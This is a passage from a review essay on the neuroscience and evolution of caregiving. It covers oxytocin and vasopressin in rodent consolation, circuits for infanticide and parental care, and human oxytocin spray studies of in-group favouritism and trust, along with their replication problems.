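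The mice that Tsuneoka and colleagues bred without oxytocin receptors also lacked the vasopressin 1a receptor, but they cared for pups almost normally under low stress. Comforting a cagemate in pain therefore seems to need a receptor that parental care can do without. The parental care system might still contribute to comforting at a later stage, since both depend on the ventral tegmental area. But vasopressin's role in the amygdala is unlikely to be a simple reuse of a mechanism that parental care needs.

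Differences between the experiments may explain why comforting depended on oxytocin in voles but not in mice. The psychologist Jonathan Fadok (2026), in *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving*, a commentary on the mouse study, notes that mice without the gene may have compensated during development. A drug given to an adult leaves no time for this. However, Geng and colleagues also blocked oxytocin receptors in or near the central amygdala of normal adult mice, and comforting continued. They did not block these receptors in the cingulate cortex, where oxytocin mattered in voles. The experiments also differed in the source of distress and in the relationship between the animals. Burkett and colleagues gave the drug to males with female mates, while Geng and colleagues mostly studied male cagemates.

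Fadok adds that most of the experiments on how the vasopressin path works used males, which matters because vasopressin often affects the sexes differently. The researchers also did not test unfamiliar mice. He thinks the path could serve only caregiving, or could turn many kinds of social arousal into friendly contact. The second possibility would make it a poor candidate for an inherited response to need.

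### Voles without oxytocin receptors

Pair bonding is another behaviour that many researchers trace to parental care, and drug experiments had long suggested that prairie voles need oxytocin for it. Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, tested this by editing the oxytocin receptor gene in vole embryos to produce three lines without working receptors. Males and females from these lines still preferred their mates to strangers of the opposite sex in several versions of the test.

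The voles also behaved as parents. Mothers without the receptor gave birth to healthy pups and nursed many to weaning, although UCSF's *Fresh Questions About Oxytocin as the 'Love Hormone' Behind Pair Bonding* (2023) reports they produced less milk than other mothers. Both parental care and attachment among adults persisted without the receptor, though its loss should have damaged both if oxytocin were the essential link between them.

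One explanation is that vasopressin took over oxytocin's role during development. Blocking the vasopressin 1a receptor before mating can prevent male prairie voles from preferring their partners. Another explanation is that the older drugs affected more than the oxytocin receptor. Either explanation makes it risky to conclude that two behaviours share an origin just because they respond to the same drug.

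Losing the receptor may affect other relationships more. Kitano, Yamagishi and colleagues (2022), in *Helping behavior in prairie voles*, put a vole in 2.5 centimetres of water, next to a dry area that held its littermate. The littermate could let it out by opening a round door. Normal voles became faster at this over seven daily sessions. Eight voles without oxytocin receptors opened the door less often, spent less time near the soaked vole and huddled with it less afterwards.

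This could mean that friendly relationships between siblings depend more on oxytocin than pair bonds do, but the experiment has several weaknesses. The voles without the receptor avoided the water more when they explored the box beforehand, so they may have disliked going near the pool. They also came from a different family line than the normal voles. Kitano and colleagues did not test them with a dry littermate, so we can't tell whether they were less interested in company of any kind.

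### Why rodents help one another

Experiments on rats have prompted most of the argument about why rodents help. *Validating Rat Model of Empathy for Pain* describes one of the earliest, in which Russell Church found in 1959 that rats stopped pressing a bar for food while another rat received shocks. They might have stopped out of concern or out of fear, since frightened rats also stop eating. A few years later, Rice and Gainer found that rats pressed a bar more often when doing so released a distressed rat hanging from a hoist. That is harder to explain by fear alone, though the rats might have wanted to end the squealing.

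In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason reported that rats open a door to free a companion trapped in a narrow tube. Critics replied that the free rat might only want company, since opening the door both helps the trapped rat and gives the free rat contact with it.

Kitano and colleagues tested this objection in voles by leaving the pool empty, so that the littermate was comfortable but opening the door still gave the helper two minutes of contact. Helpers opened the door less often and more slowly than they did for soaked littermates, which suggests that contact was not their only motive. But some helpers still became faster at freeing a dry littermate, and the two groups did not differ statistically significantly in how quickly they improved. Helpers also spent about as much time near a dry littermate as near a soaked one.

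Kitano and colleagues cite stronger evidence from experiments in which rodents helped even though they could not interact afterwards with the animal they had helped. They also report that rats help strangers as readily as cagemates. The prospect of company may still make helping more attractive, but it does not seem to explain all helping.

A second possibility is that rodents help others because doing so relieves their own stress. Rats help less after taking a drug that reduces anxiety, and Geng and colleagues found that mice comforted cagemates less after a drug that blocks the start of the stress response. Mice that could see and smell a cagemate in pain but not touch it had higher stress hormone levels than mice that could groom it. Among pairs that could touch, more grooming went with lower levels in both animals. Fadok points out that a single hormone measurement at the end cannot show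 how either animal's state changed over time.

The drug results do not settle whether the animals care about their companions, because a caring animal might also need to feel some alarm before it notices that anything is wrong. Researchers who study human motives therefore ask whether people help even when they could easily leave. In the choice test, normal mice could have avoided the cagemate in pain but spent more time near it. An animal that only wanted to escape distress would probably have stayed away, unless it expected contact to calm it. Curiosity could also explain some of the approach.

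Mice licked the sore spot that an injured mouse could not reach, which is the best sign that their response suits the other animal's need. But they might still lick wounds only because licking relieves their own tension.

If rodents comfort others mainly to relieve their own distress, that would count against psychological altruism. But comforting could still come from parental care, since a mother may also retrieve a pup partly to stop its unpleasant calls.

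A useful experiment would give a mouse another way to calm down, such as a dark nest where it could not see, hear or smell its injured cagemate. If the mouse stayed in the nest, a drive to relieve its own distress would explain most of its behaviour. That explanation would be less convincing if the mouse kept returning to groom a cagemate that could not groom it back, and so would the explanation that it wanted contact.

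### Fear contagion in zebrafish

Zebrafish scatter their eggs and do not tend them, unlike the mammals and birds that researchers usually cite for emotional contagion. In *Evolutionarily conserved role of oxytocin in social fear contagion in zebrafish*, Akinrinade, Kareklas and colleagues (2023) found that zebrafish still catch fear from one another and need oxytocin to do so. A normal zebrafish freezes when it sees a distressed fish in a separate tank. According to *The Role of Oxytocin in Early-Life-Stress-Related Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, fish without oxytocin or its receptors do not freeze.

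Emotional contagion in zebrafish involves brain regions including the striatum and the lateral septum, which correspond to regions involved in contagion in rodents. The zebrafish regions receive signals from oxytocin neurons in the preoptic area. Akinrinade and colleagues conclude that oxytocin's role in basic empathic behaviour has persisted across vertebrates.

If fish and mammals inherited oxytocin's role in emotional contagion from a common ancestor, oxytocin helped animals share fear before any mammal nursed its young, and mammalian parenting later made use of an existing chemical signal. For this part of the system, that would reverse the usual account, in which parental care came first. Fish and mammals might instead have evolved this use of oxytocin separately, but the matching brain regions make that somewhat less likely. The match is incomplete, since the consolation experiment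 in voles pointed to the anterior cingulate cortex.

Emotional contagion also has a benefit unrelated to parenting. A fish that freezes when its neighbour does is protecting itself. The ecologist Carl Safina told Associated Press (2023) that catching fear helps an animal stay alive when any member of its group spots a predator.

This leaves room for a narrower version of the parental hypothesis, in which emotional contagion is older than parental care but consolation is not. Zebrafish share fear, but the experiment did not show them comforting each other. Voles and mice approach a distressed companion and groom it. Parental care could have added this response to contagion by giving mammals a reason to approach a distressed animal and a way to relieve its distress.

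The evidence from fish is also mixed on whether oxytocin has a general role in empathy. *Social isolation modulates appetite and avoidance behavior via a common oxytocinergic circuit*, a study of zebrafish larvae, argues that oxytocin signals in fish are not necessarily prosocial and may have changed as animals evolved more complex social lives. It cites work in which losing an oxytocin receptor enhanced social development.

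Hans Hofmann, an evolutionary neuroscientist, described oxytocin to the Associated Press as "a thermostat that determines what is socially salient". In his view, it can promote flight from danger in one situation and courtship in another. *Oxytocin Receptors Regulate Social Preference in Zebrafish* reports that researchers have found some form of the peptide in every vertebrate they have examined. Many of these animals provide no parental care, so a behaviour's dependence on oxytocin is poor evidence that the behaviour began as care for young.

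## When parents withhold care, neglect or kill young

Virgin female laboratory mice usually ignore pups or look after them, but after a few hours without food about 60% attack them. Other mammals also withhold care, abandon young or kill them when food is short, when rivals are near or when the young are not their own. If care for others is built on parental care, it may fail under some of the same conditions. This could help test the hypothesis. If both behaviours depend on the same system, conditions that lead a mouse to attack pups should also make it worse at comforting adults.

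### Why selection favours conditional care

Milk a mother gives to one litter cannot feed the next. According to Jamieson and Kohl, selection favours care when investing in current young raises a parent's lifetime reproductive success more than other uses of the same time and energy. During a famine, a female who gives up a litter and breeds again the next year may leave more descendants than one who starves with her young.

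In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that parents and offspring should often disagree about how much care the offspring gets. Let B be the benefit of some extra care to one young animal, and C the resulting loss to its mother's later young, both measured in expected descendants. The mother is equally related to all her young, so she gains as long as C is less than B. The young animal is fully related to itself but only half related to a full sibling, so only half of the loss counts against it, and it gains as long as C is less than 2B.

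Suppose another week of milk gives a pup a benefit of 3. The table weights each benefit and cost by relatedness, which is ½ between a mother and any of her young.

| Cost to later full siblings | Net gain for the mother | Net gain for the pup |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = +0.5 | 3 − ½ × 2 = +2 |
| 4 | ½ × 3 − ½ × 4 = −0.5 | 3 − ½ × 4 = +1 |
| 7 | ½ × 3 − ½ × 7 = −2 | 3 − ½ × 7 = −0.5 |

When the cost is 4, the mother does better if she stops, but the pup does better if she continues. Their interests conflict whenever the cost is between 3 and 6. If the later young have a different father, the pup is related to them by a quarter, and the conflict extends to a cost of 12.

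These numbers are invented because B and C are very hard to measure in real animals. Neither the mother nor the pup has to calculate anything, but the argument still explains why weaning is often a struggle. As a pup grows, milk benefits it less and burdens its mother more, so at some point she should stop nursing while the pup should still want to feed.

The argument also complicates the idea, shared by McDougall and Preston, that signs of distress trigger care. Selection should favour young that exaggerate their need and parents that don't answer every cry. We should therefore expect parents to have some way of refusing care as well as giving it.

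### Circuits that oppose care

A parent might refuse care simply because the neurons that promote it are inactive. *Parenting*, a review of the neural circuits underlying parental behavior, concludes that infanticide also depends on separate circuits.

In *Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area promote infant-directed neglect and aggression*, Autry, Wu and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons that were active when virgin male mice attacked pups. They found many in the perifornical area, a small part of the hypothalamus, and just over half of these made a signalling molecule called urocortin-3. The urocortin-3 neurons were not significantly more active when mice fought other adults, defended a litter, killed prey or were under stress.

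When the researchers silenced these neurons with light, fewer virgin males attacked pups, and those that did took longer to start. The effect lasted into a later session without the light. However, reducing the males' hostility did not make them care for the pups.

Activating the neurons in virgin females had roughly the opposite effect. Females normally retrieve pups better with practice, but by the second session of stimulation these females retrieved fewer pups and took longer. Three rattled their tails at pups, which is a threat, but attacks did not increase significantly. Neglect and attack may depend on different connections. Jamieson and Kohl report that stimulating one of the neurons' pathways makes mice investigate pups less, another makes them recoil from pups, and a third makes them attack.

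Long Mei and colleagues (2023) found another group of opposing neurons in the principal nucleus of the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (BNST). According to NYU Langone Health, blocking this nucleus almost always prevented female mice from killing pups. Activating it made mothers and females without young attack pups within a second in nearly all trials, though they rarely attacked other adults. Damage to the BNST can also disrupt care in rats, so the region as a whole must contain neurons with different effects on how animals treat pups.

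According to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Emotional Switchboard in Mouse Brain Reveals Infanticide Trigger*, these BNST neurons and neurons in the medial preoptic area (MPOA) inhibit each other. When the MPOA neurons are more active, they quieten the BNST neurons, which then inhibit the MPOA less, and this tends to push the circuit towards either care or attack. The balance favours the BNST in virgins, but in mothers the MPOA neurons become easier to excite and the BNST neurons harder to excite.

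Mothers retain the circuit for killing pups, since artificial stimulation can still activate it. *Estrogen Receptor Alpha–Expressing Neurons in Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis*, a review, reports that maternal behaviour returned to normal when the stimulation stopped. Serotonin also influences how females respond to pups. Xiao, Chen and colleagues, in *Concerted actions of distinct serotonin neurons orchestrate female pup care behavior*, found that serotonin neurons connecting to the MPOA promote care in mothers, while a separate set connecting to the BNST suppresses contact with pups in virgins.

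It is unclear whether these circuits also restrain comforting. Male mice readily groom stressed partners, even though virgin males often attack pups. Comforting may therefore use some of the neurons that promote care without being restrained by the same circuits.

### Hunger and hormones in virgin females

Cao, Ammari and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression*, deprived virgin female mice of food and then gave them pups. The proportion that attacked the pups rose with food deprivation, levelled off after about three hours, and fell again once the mice had eaten. Even females that had cared for pups before the test attacked them. Hungry females were no more likely than fed ones to attack adult intruders, and no more anxious in standard tests.

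The hungry female mice did not seem to mistake the pups for food. The neurons that drive hunger normally become less active when a mouse detects food, but they became more active when these females investigated pups. Ethical and legal rules prevented the researchers from testing whether the females would eat the pups.

The hunger neurons connect to the MPOA, where they release a signalling molecule called neuropeptide Y. Stimulating this connection for 30 minutes before the test made all the well-fed females attack pups, while stimulating it for 15 minutes had no effect. Reducing neuropeptide Y in the connection delayed attacks by hungry females but did not stop them.

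Whether a hungry female attacked also depended on the stage of her reproductive cycle, which lasts four or five days. In oestrus, when females are fertile, 32% attacked, compared with 70% in metestrus, the next stage. The proportion of females that attacked followed the ratio of progesterone to oestradiol, not the level of either hormone alone, but the ratio predicted only a little of the variation between individuals.

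Experiments on the hormone receptors provide stronger evidence. When Cao and colleagues deleted the oestrogen receptor in the MPOA, all the hungry females attacked, compared with the 40% predicted from their cycle stages. When the progesterone receptor was deleted instead, 23% of hungry females attacked, compared with a predicted 53%. Neither deletion made well-fed females attack.

Hunger and hormones both affect a type of ion channel that keeps MPOA neurons excitable. The hormone ratio changes how many channels the neurons have, while hunger acts through neuropeptide Y, which inhibits the channels. The neurons have fewer channels in metestrus, so hunger can quieten the neurons more easily then. Blocking the channels with a drug made well-fed females attack pups, though only four mice received it.

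In single-cell recordings, many MPOA neurons changed their activity during attacks, and these neurons often responded when the same mouse groomed pups. Even care and attack can therefore share MPOA neurons, which is another reason not to infer a shared motive from overlap alone.

Experience makes care much less sensitive to circumstances. Jamieson and Kohl report that hunger does not make virgin females attack if they have already had repeated contact with pups. In virgin female rats, a hormone that starts the stress response reduces care and at high doses causes killing, but earlier experience with pups prevents the killing. Mother mice facing a threat tend to run towards an exposed pup and carry it to safety instead of fleeing.

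### How male mice switch from killing to care

Akst explains in *The Infanticidal-to-Paternal Switch* that male laboratory mice often kill pups they meet, but not if they mated about three weeks earlier. Mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks, so this timing makes a male likely to spare his own young. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* reports that killing becomes less common as the birth approaches, before the male has met any of his pups.

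Virgin male mice can care for pups, but signals from the pups normally provoke them to attack. Mice detect some of these signals with the vomeronasal organ, a sense organ in the nose. Jamieson and Kohl report that virgin males without a working vomeronasal organ care for pups instead of attacking them.

Fathers, like mothers, can still kill pups after the switch to care. The fatherhood review describes neurons near the amygdala that signal to the MPOA and, when activated, make even fathers more infanticidal. Oxytocin neurons normally restrain this pathway by exciting local cells that inhibit it. Here oxytocin supports care by suppressing infanticide rather than by making pups more attractive.

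### Crowding and agouti in African striped mice

Some male African striped mice feed, groom and huddle with pups, including pups they did not father. In *Agouti integrates environmental cues to regulate paternal behaviour*, Rogers, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that males that had lived alone after weaning cared for pups more, while males from more crowded groups were more likely to kill them. According to The Transmitter's *Single gene sways caregiving circuits, behavior in male mice*, the researchers had expected the opposite because growing up alone is stressful for most mice.

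The caring males had more activity in the MPOA and less agouti there, a protein best known for its effect on fur colour. When researchers used a virus to raise agouti in the MPOA of males that had tolerated pups, the males cared for them less and killed more. Moving aggressive males out of a group for 16 days lowered their agouti and made them more tolerant. The move also changed much else in their lives, so the virus experiment is better evidence that agouti matters.

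Catherine Dulac, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told The Transmitter that paternal care is the default in these mice and that some circumstances repress it. The researchers found no new types of neuron in caring males, which supports her view that males need no special circuit for fatherhood.

Food and hunger made no difference to the striped mice. The Transmitter contrasts this with earlier work in which a related protein, AgRP, reduced maternal care when food was scarce. But Cao and colleagues found that reducing AgRP in the connection to the MPOA did not affect attacks, while reducing neuropeptide Y delayed them. Different species or sexes may therefore stop caring for young in response to different conditions.

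Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Mice Are Doting Dads While Others Ignore or Attack Their Offspring* reports that Ricardo Mallarino and the other researchers suspect crowding signals competition, which might make it better for a male to look after himself than to invest in young. This is plausible, but it's unclear how well the cages represent life in the wild. Neville Pillay, who studies animal behaviour, told The Transmitter that when wild striped mice live in groups, males and females share the care of young. The study tested only males, and Rogers says in Hughes-Castleberry's *Scientists find genetic 'switch' in mice* that there is no current evidence that agouti has this function in other mammals.

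Living with more companions reduced these males' care for young. This result does not fit easily with a simple account in which parental care gradually widened into friendliness towards companions. Friendly contact and parental care can evidently compete, even if they share an origin.

### Infanticide across mammals

In the 1970s, Sarah Hrdy observed male langurs, a kind of monkey, killing infants. Harvard University describes the killings as a flashpoint in the study of animal behaviour. Hrdy argued that a male who takes over a group gains by killing unweaned infants fathered by other males, because their mothers stop nursing and can conceive again sooner. Some critics thought the killings were abnormal behaviour caused by crowding.

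Later comparisons of many species by the biologists Dieter Lukas and Elise Huchard supported an evolutionary explanation. They found that infanticide by males evolves mainly in social mammals where a few males father most of the young. Infanticide by females is more common where females breed in groups and their young compete with those of other females for food, shelter or care. Females occasionally kill even the young of close relatives.

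In some species, virgin animals of either sex may kill pups. *PVN-mPFC OT projections modulate pup-directed pup care or attacking* reports that some virgin mandarin voles care for pups and others kill them, although both parents raise the young in this species.

Most of these killings don't show parents turning against their own young. *Killing behaviors in rodents* (d'Isa, Bebas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes infanticide by parents from infanticide by other animals. A male langur who kills a rival's infant may later protect his own, so his care is selective. Care can also depend on conditions within the family. Autry and colleagues note that females in many species cull their own litters when food is short or predators are a serious risk.

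### Hrdy's account of human mothers

In *Mother Nature* (1999), Hrdy argued that human mothers do not automatically commit to every baby. A mother's commitment depends partly on whether she has help, whether she can feed the baby, and whether an older child still needs her. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, large numbers of poor mothers left newborns at foundling homes, where many of the babies died. These women often had no partner or relatives to support them, and many faced destitution or disgrace if they kept the child.

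Hrdy does not conclude that these mothers lacked maternal feeling. She thinks attachment develops through contact, and that a mother is most likely to give up a baby in the first days after birth. She describes a French charity hospital where fewer poor mothers abandoned their babies after the hospital required them to stay with the babies for several days. That fits her account, but the mothers also received food and shelter during their stay, and the staff may have pressed them to keep their children.

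Hrdy expects human mothers to be sensitive to how much support they have, because they have long depended on fathers, grandmothers and other helpers. If she is right, when a mother withdraws care, it is often because she lacks support, and helping her may protect the child better than appealing to her instincts.

The mouse experiments cannot explain these decisions. A woman leaving a baby at a foundling home was weighing law, religion, money and what she believed would happen to the child. Autry and colleagues note that stress is a major risk factor for mental illness around the time of birth and for difficulties between parents and infants, but most parents under severe stress never harm their children. Dayu Lin, the senior researcher on the BNST study, also cautions that nobody knows whether the BNST and MPOA have the same roles in humans.

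### How parents direct care to their own young

Sheep and mice restrict care in different ways. Lambs can walk soon after birth and mix with others in the flock, so a ewe that fed every lamb would give much of her milk to other ewes' young. Instead, a ewe learns the smell of her own lamb and usually drives others away. Mouse pups can't leave the nest, so a mother that cares for any pups in her nest will usually be caring for her own. Caring for whatever young are in the nest can fail, as it does when birds feed a cuckoo chick.

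A made-up example shows why the simpler rule can be better. Suppose a mouse finds 100 pups in her nest over her lifetime, and 98 are her own. If she accepts them all, she wastes milk on two strangers. If she checks each pup and wrongly rejects 5% of her own, she loses about five to avoid feeding those two. Checking is better only if feeding a stranger harms her as much as losing about two and a half of her own pups. If half the pups were strangers, she would lose two or three of her own at the same error rate and avoid feeding 50 strangers.

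A male mouse's three-week rule is also indirect, because it depends on when he mated, not on recognising his young. These rules allow care to extend to unrelated infants. NYU Langone Health reports that new mothers tended not to kill pups, their own or others'. Xiao and colleagues note that females of many species care extensively for unrelated infants after giving birth. Motherhood seems to change how these females respond to infants in general.

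Loose rules of this kind do not explain care for adults, because they allow a female to care for another female's infant but not for an adult. Selection might also tighten the rules if caring for strangers reduced a female's own reproductive success too much.

If adults comfort each other through misdirected parental care, species that strictly recognize their own young might comfort fewer adults. Prairie voles do not fit this prediction neatly, because they are more selective about which adults they comfort than about which pups they look after.

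### Unconditional love and the limits of help

Selection has produced parents that sometimes stop caring for their young, and in mice the neurons for attacking pups remain even in devoted mothers. People often treat parental love as the model of unconditional concern, but the animal evidence shows that it is not unconditional, if that means caring for any of their young in any circumstances. Critics of giving AI systems maternal instincts can make the same objection.

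But parental love could be unconditional in other ways. A mother doesn't usually require her baby to repay her, and nothing in these experiments suggests otherwise. Her care may also become hard to disrupt once it has begun, as it does in experienced mice. And a desire isn't selfish just because it arises only under certain conditions. A father might have come to love his daughter only because he had enough food and help when she was born, and still want her to be happy for her own sake.

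Conditional care may even support Preston's offspring care model, because the model includes avoidance as well as approach. The mouse experiments suggest that researchers could predict failures to help, instead of explaining them afterwards, by measuring an animal's hunger, estrous cycle stage and experience with pups before observing its behavior.

Researchers could test whether comforting depends on the same MPOA neurons as parental care by depriving virgin female mice of food and then giving each one a stressed cagemate instead of a pup. If it does, hungry females should comfort less, the drop should be larger in metoestrus than in oestrus, and earlier contact with pups should protect against it. A general effect of hunger, such as spending more time searching for food, would not explain the whole pattern, and neither would a theory in which mice help according to need or the burden of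 helping. If hunger turned females against pups but did not change their comforting, comforting would have to depend on neurons that hunger does not quieten.

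## Oxytocin, favouritism toward the in-group and defensive aggression

Virgin female mice rarely attack a strange adult that enters their cage, but mothers attack readily in the first week after giving birth. They aim for the head and genitals more than fighting males do. Mothers that lick and feed their young are thus also violent towards animals that might harm the pups.

Some researchers think that a system that evolved to protect young now makes people generous to their own group and hostile to outsiders, and that oxytocin contributes to both. Experiments with oxytocin nasal sprays made the idea famous. They offer some evidence that oxytocin increases favouritism but much less that it increases hostility, and other findings from nasal-spray studies have failed to replicate.

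### How nursing mothers come to attack intruders

Maternal aggression protects pups from adults that might kill them, as unrelated males often do. *Neuroendocrine regulation of female aggression* reports that in most rodents this aggression rises sharply in the first week of nursing, declines over the second half of the nursing period and disappears around weaning, or when researchers remove the pups. In *Wired for motherhood*, mother mice attacked unfamiliar males in their home cage but not elsewhere. *Inhibition of the medial amygdala disrupts escalated aggression in lactating female mice* notes that rodent mothers attack in the home cage even if the pups are out of it during the test. Mothers therefore seem to defend the nest even when they can't see a pup in danger.

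Some researchers call this aggression prosocial, because the mother risks injury to protect others, although those others are usually her own pups.

Stagkourakis, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Maternal Aggression Driven by the Transient Mobilisation of a Dormant Hormone-Sensitive Circuit*, studied a group of neurons in the ventral premammillary nucleus, part of the hypothalamus. These neurons contribute to fights between males. They are quiet in virgin females but become very easy to excite during nursing, and both prolactin and oxytocin excite them. Controlling the neurons with light, or killing them, strongly affected maternal aggression. Activating them also disrupted other maternal behaviour, so defence and care seem to compete.

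In the journal version of the paper, the researchers conclude that prolactin and oxytocin acting on this region would not be enough to make a virgin female attack. Even activating the neurons directly with light did not trigger attacks in virgins or in nursing mothers that were not already aggressive. Pregnancy or nursing must change other parts of the circuit as well.

Prolactin's role is disputed. Georgescu and colleagues proposed that it reduces aggression by acting on another part of the hypothalamus, and Stagkourakis and colleagues reply that deleting prolactin receptors from one region may hide what the hormone does across the whole brain. The human evidence is only correlational. *The Prolactin Family of Hormones as Regulators of Maternal Mood and Behavior* reports more aggression in breastfeeding women than in women who feed their babies formula or have no children, but these groups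 may differ in many ways besides prolactin levels.

Care and defence can also occur separately. *Wired for motherhood* reports that virgin female mice kept with a mother and her litter for five days looked after the pups but did not attack intruders, although they had a nest to defend. If care for friends and strangers is an extension of the care these virgins gave, it need not involve hostility. The neurons that drive a mother's attacks are also involved in fights between males, so people could be hostile to outsiders without using the parental care system.

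### From defending pups to defending a group

The argument that care for the group grew out of parental care relies heavily on oxytocin. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* suggests that the oxytocin system first supported the bond between mother and young, and that evolution probably co-opted it for bonds between mates and between unrelated companions. The paper also notes that rat mothers release more oxytocin when they face aggression, and that the hormone contributes to their defence of their young. Carsten De Dreu, a psychologist then at the University of Amsterdam, proposed that oxytocin produces a similar "tend and defend" response in people.

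To test this, researchers have to separate favouritism toward insiders from hostility toward outsiders, which are easy to confuse. The review *Oxytocin has 'tend-and-defend' functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates* defines α_I as how much a person cares about what happens to insiders and α_O as how much the person cares about what happens to outsiders. Favouritism means only that α_I is greater than α_O. A father who buys a bicycle for his daughter and not for the boy next door shows favouritism, but he may still wish the boy well. Hostility requires α_O to be below zero, so that the person finds harm to outsiders attractive in itself.

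In *The neuropeptide oxytocin regulates parochial altruism in intergroup conflict among humans* (2010), De Dreu and colleagues used an economic game that separates these attitudes. Men sprayed either oxytocin or a placebo into their noses, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which. They then joined groups of three and chose whether to keep each euro they had, put it into a pool that helped their own group, or put it into a pool that helped their group and harmed a rival group.

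| Use of one euro | The player | Each of two fellow members | Each of three outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | +€1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Put it in the helping pool | +€0.50 | +€0.50 | 0 |
| Put it in the harming pool | +€0.50 | +€0.50 | −€0.50 |

A purely selfish player keeps everything. Putting a euro in the helping pool costs the player 50 cents and gives his two fellow members a euro between them, so he should contribute if α_I is more than one half. Putting it in the harming pool benefits insiders just as much but also takes a total of €1.50 from outsiders. A player has no reason to choose the harming pool unless he wants outsiders to lose, perhaps so that his own group gets further ahead.

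Men who took oxytocin put more into the helping pool but no more into the harming pool. By this measure, oxytocin increased favouritism without creating hostility. In further experiments, men who took oxytocin were also less willing to cooperate with a rival group when that group could do them serious harm, but not when they only stood to gain by exploiting it. De Dreu and colleagues call this defensive rather than offensive aggression, although "aggression" is a strong word for declining to cooperate in a game about money.

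The situation in a later experiment comes closest to that of a mother defending her young. De Dreu (2012), in *Oxytocin motivates non-cooperation in intergroup conflict to protect vulnerable in-group members*, varied how much money a rival group could cost the player and how much it could cost his fellow members. When the player had a lot to lose, oxytocin made no difference. When he had little to lose but his fellow members had a lot, he cooperated less with the rivals, but only if he had taken oxytocin. So oxytocin seems to have made men defend others when they had little to lose themselves. However, the vulnerable members were adults who might lose some money, and they did not resemble infants.

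In *Oxytocin promotes coordinated out-group attack during intergroup conflict in humans*, Zhang, Gross and colleagues (2019) had 480 men play a contest over many rounds in which one group could pay to attack and the other to defend itself. Attackers who took oxytocin spent less on attacking, but over time they coordinated better and timed their attacks for when the defenders were weak, which made the attacks more profitable. This result fits maternal defence less well, since a mother mouse does not leave her nest to raid another. It looks more like improved teamwork, which people can use for attack as easily as for defence.

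### Dutch, German and Arab names

De Dreu and colleagues went further in *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011), which reports five experiments. According to National Geographic's *No love for outsiders*, the participants were 280 Dutch men, who again took either oxytocin or a placebo.

Two of the experiments used an implicit association test, in which people use two keys to sort names and words quickly. If people are faster when Dutch names share a key with positive words than when foreign names do, researchers infer that they associate Dutch people with good things. Oxytocin increased this difference, whether the foreign names were German or Arab. In another experiment, 66 men judged how strongly people in photographs would feel various emotions. The men attributed more of the emotions that people consider uniquely human, such as hope and embarrassment, to Dutch people than to Middle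 Eastern people, and oxytocin widened the gap.

The moral dilemmas separate favouritism from hostility most clearly. In one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the participant can divert it to kill one person instead. The five were unnamed, and the one had a Dutch, German or Arab name. Men who took the placebo sacrificed the named person about equally often whatever his name was. Men who took oxytocin sacrificed Dutchmen less often than foreigners. Scientific American stresses that this was because they spared more Dutchmen, not because they sacrificed more outsiders than the placebo group did.

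De Dreu and colleagues conclude that oxytocin motivates favouritism and, "to a lesser extent", hostility towards outsiders, and they suggest that it has a role in conflict and violence between groups. The dilemmas support only the claim about favouritism. But favouritism can still do harm when people have to choose who gets help. In these dilemmas, a man who spared the Dutchman let five others die. It is less clear whether he was choosing an insider over outsiders, since he may have imagined that the five nameless people were Dutch too.

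The psychologist Jennifer Bartz told National Geographic that oxytocin was amplifying biases the men already had, perhaps by making social cues more important to them. That explanation fits the experiment on emotions but not the dilemmas, where the men who took the placebo showed no bias to amplify.

In *Oxytocin and intergroup relations* (2011), Chen, Kumsta and Heinrichs objected that the data did not clearly support the claim that oxytocin promotes ethnocentrism. Their main point, summed up in the subtitle "Goodwill is not a fixed pie", was that people can feel warmer towards insiders without feeling colder towards anyone else. De Dreu and colleagues answered in *Reply to Chen et al* (2011) that goodwill may be unlimited in general, but the goodwill that oxytocin induces is limited.

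The measures make this hard to settle. An implicit association test compares response speeds, so a larger difference could come from more warmth towards the Dutch or less towards foreigners. In the dilemmas, if the gap between Dutch and foreign names is statistically significant after oxytocin but not after the placebo, that does not show that oxytocin widened the gap, because one result could fall just inside the threshold for significance and the other just outside it. Researchers have to compare the two gaps directly, which takes many more participants.

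### How reliable the spray experiments are

The five experiments from 2011 were small, with 280 men in total, or an average of about 28 per treatment in each experiment. An experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a simple difference between treatments only if the difference is at least about three quarters of a standard deviation, which would be a very large effect for an inhaled hormone. Small experiments that reach significance also tend to exaggerate the effect. Zhang and colleagues tested 480 men, but members of a group influence one another, so their study has far fewer independent observations than that.

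Researchers also disagree about how much oxytocin reaches the brain from a nasal spray. Oxytocin in the blood enters the brain poorly. Some of the spray gets into the blood, and people might be responding to its effects on other organs.

Research on trust offers the best check on the method. In a trust game, an investor decides how much money to send to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it, and the trustee decides how much to send back. In 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that investors sent more after taking oxytocin. Later replications had mixed results, but they left out the brief contact between investors and trustees in the original experiment. In *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust*, Fehr, Declerck and colleagues (2020) restored that contact and tested enough people to have more than a 95% chance of detecting the effect, but found none.

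Kroll and colleagues then tested another 211 people and also found no effect. They pooled their results with data from 321 people in the 2020 study and concluded that any effect is probably too small for most laboratories to study. Discover's *More doubts over the oxytocin and trust theory* describes an experiment that measured trust by whether people left a sensitive document in an open envelope. People who took oxytocin were more likely to do so, but the same researchers failed to repeat the result in two further attempts.

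The most recent evidence is more favourable, but only for people who trust others little. In 2020, Fehr, Declerck and colleagues saw signs that oxytocin might increase such people's trust when they had no contact with the trustee. This came from an exploratory analysis, so they said it needed confirmation. Vogt, Bengart and colleagues (2026), in *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*, specified the prediction in advance and tested 359 such men in complete anonymity. Oxytocin increased the amount they sent by roughly 15%. The preceding working paper, *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust* (2025), reports an estimate of 16.9% when 219 people from an earlier sample are included.

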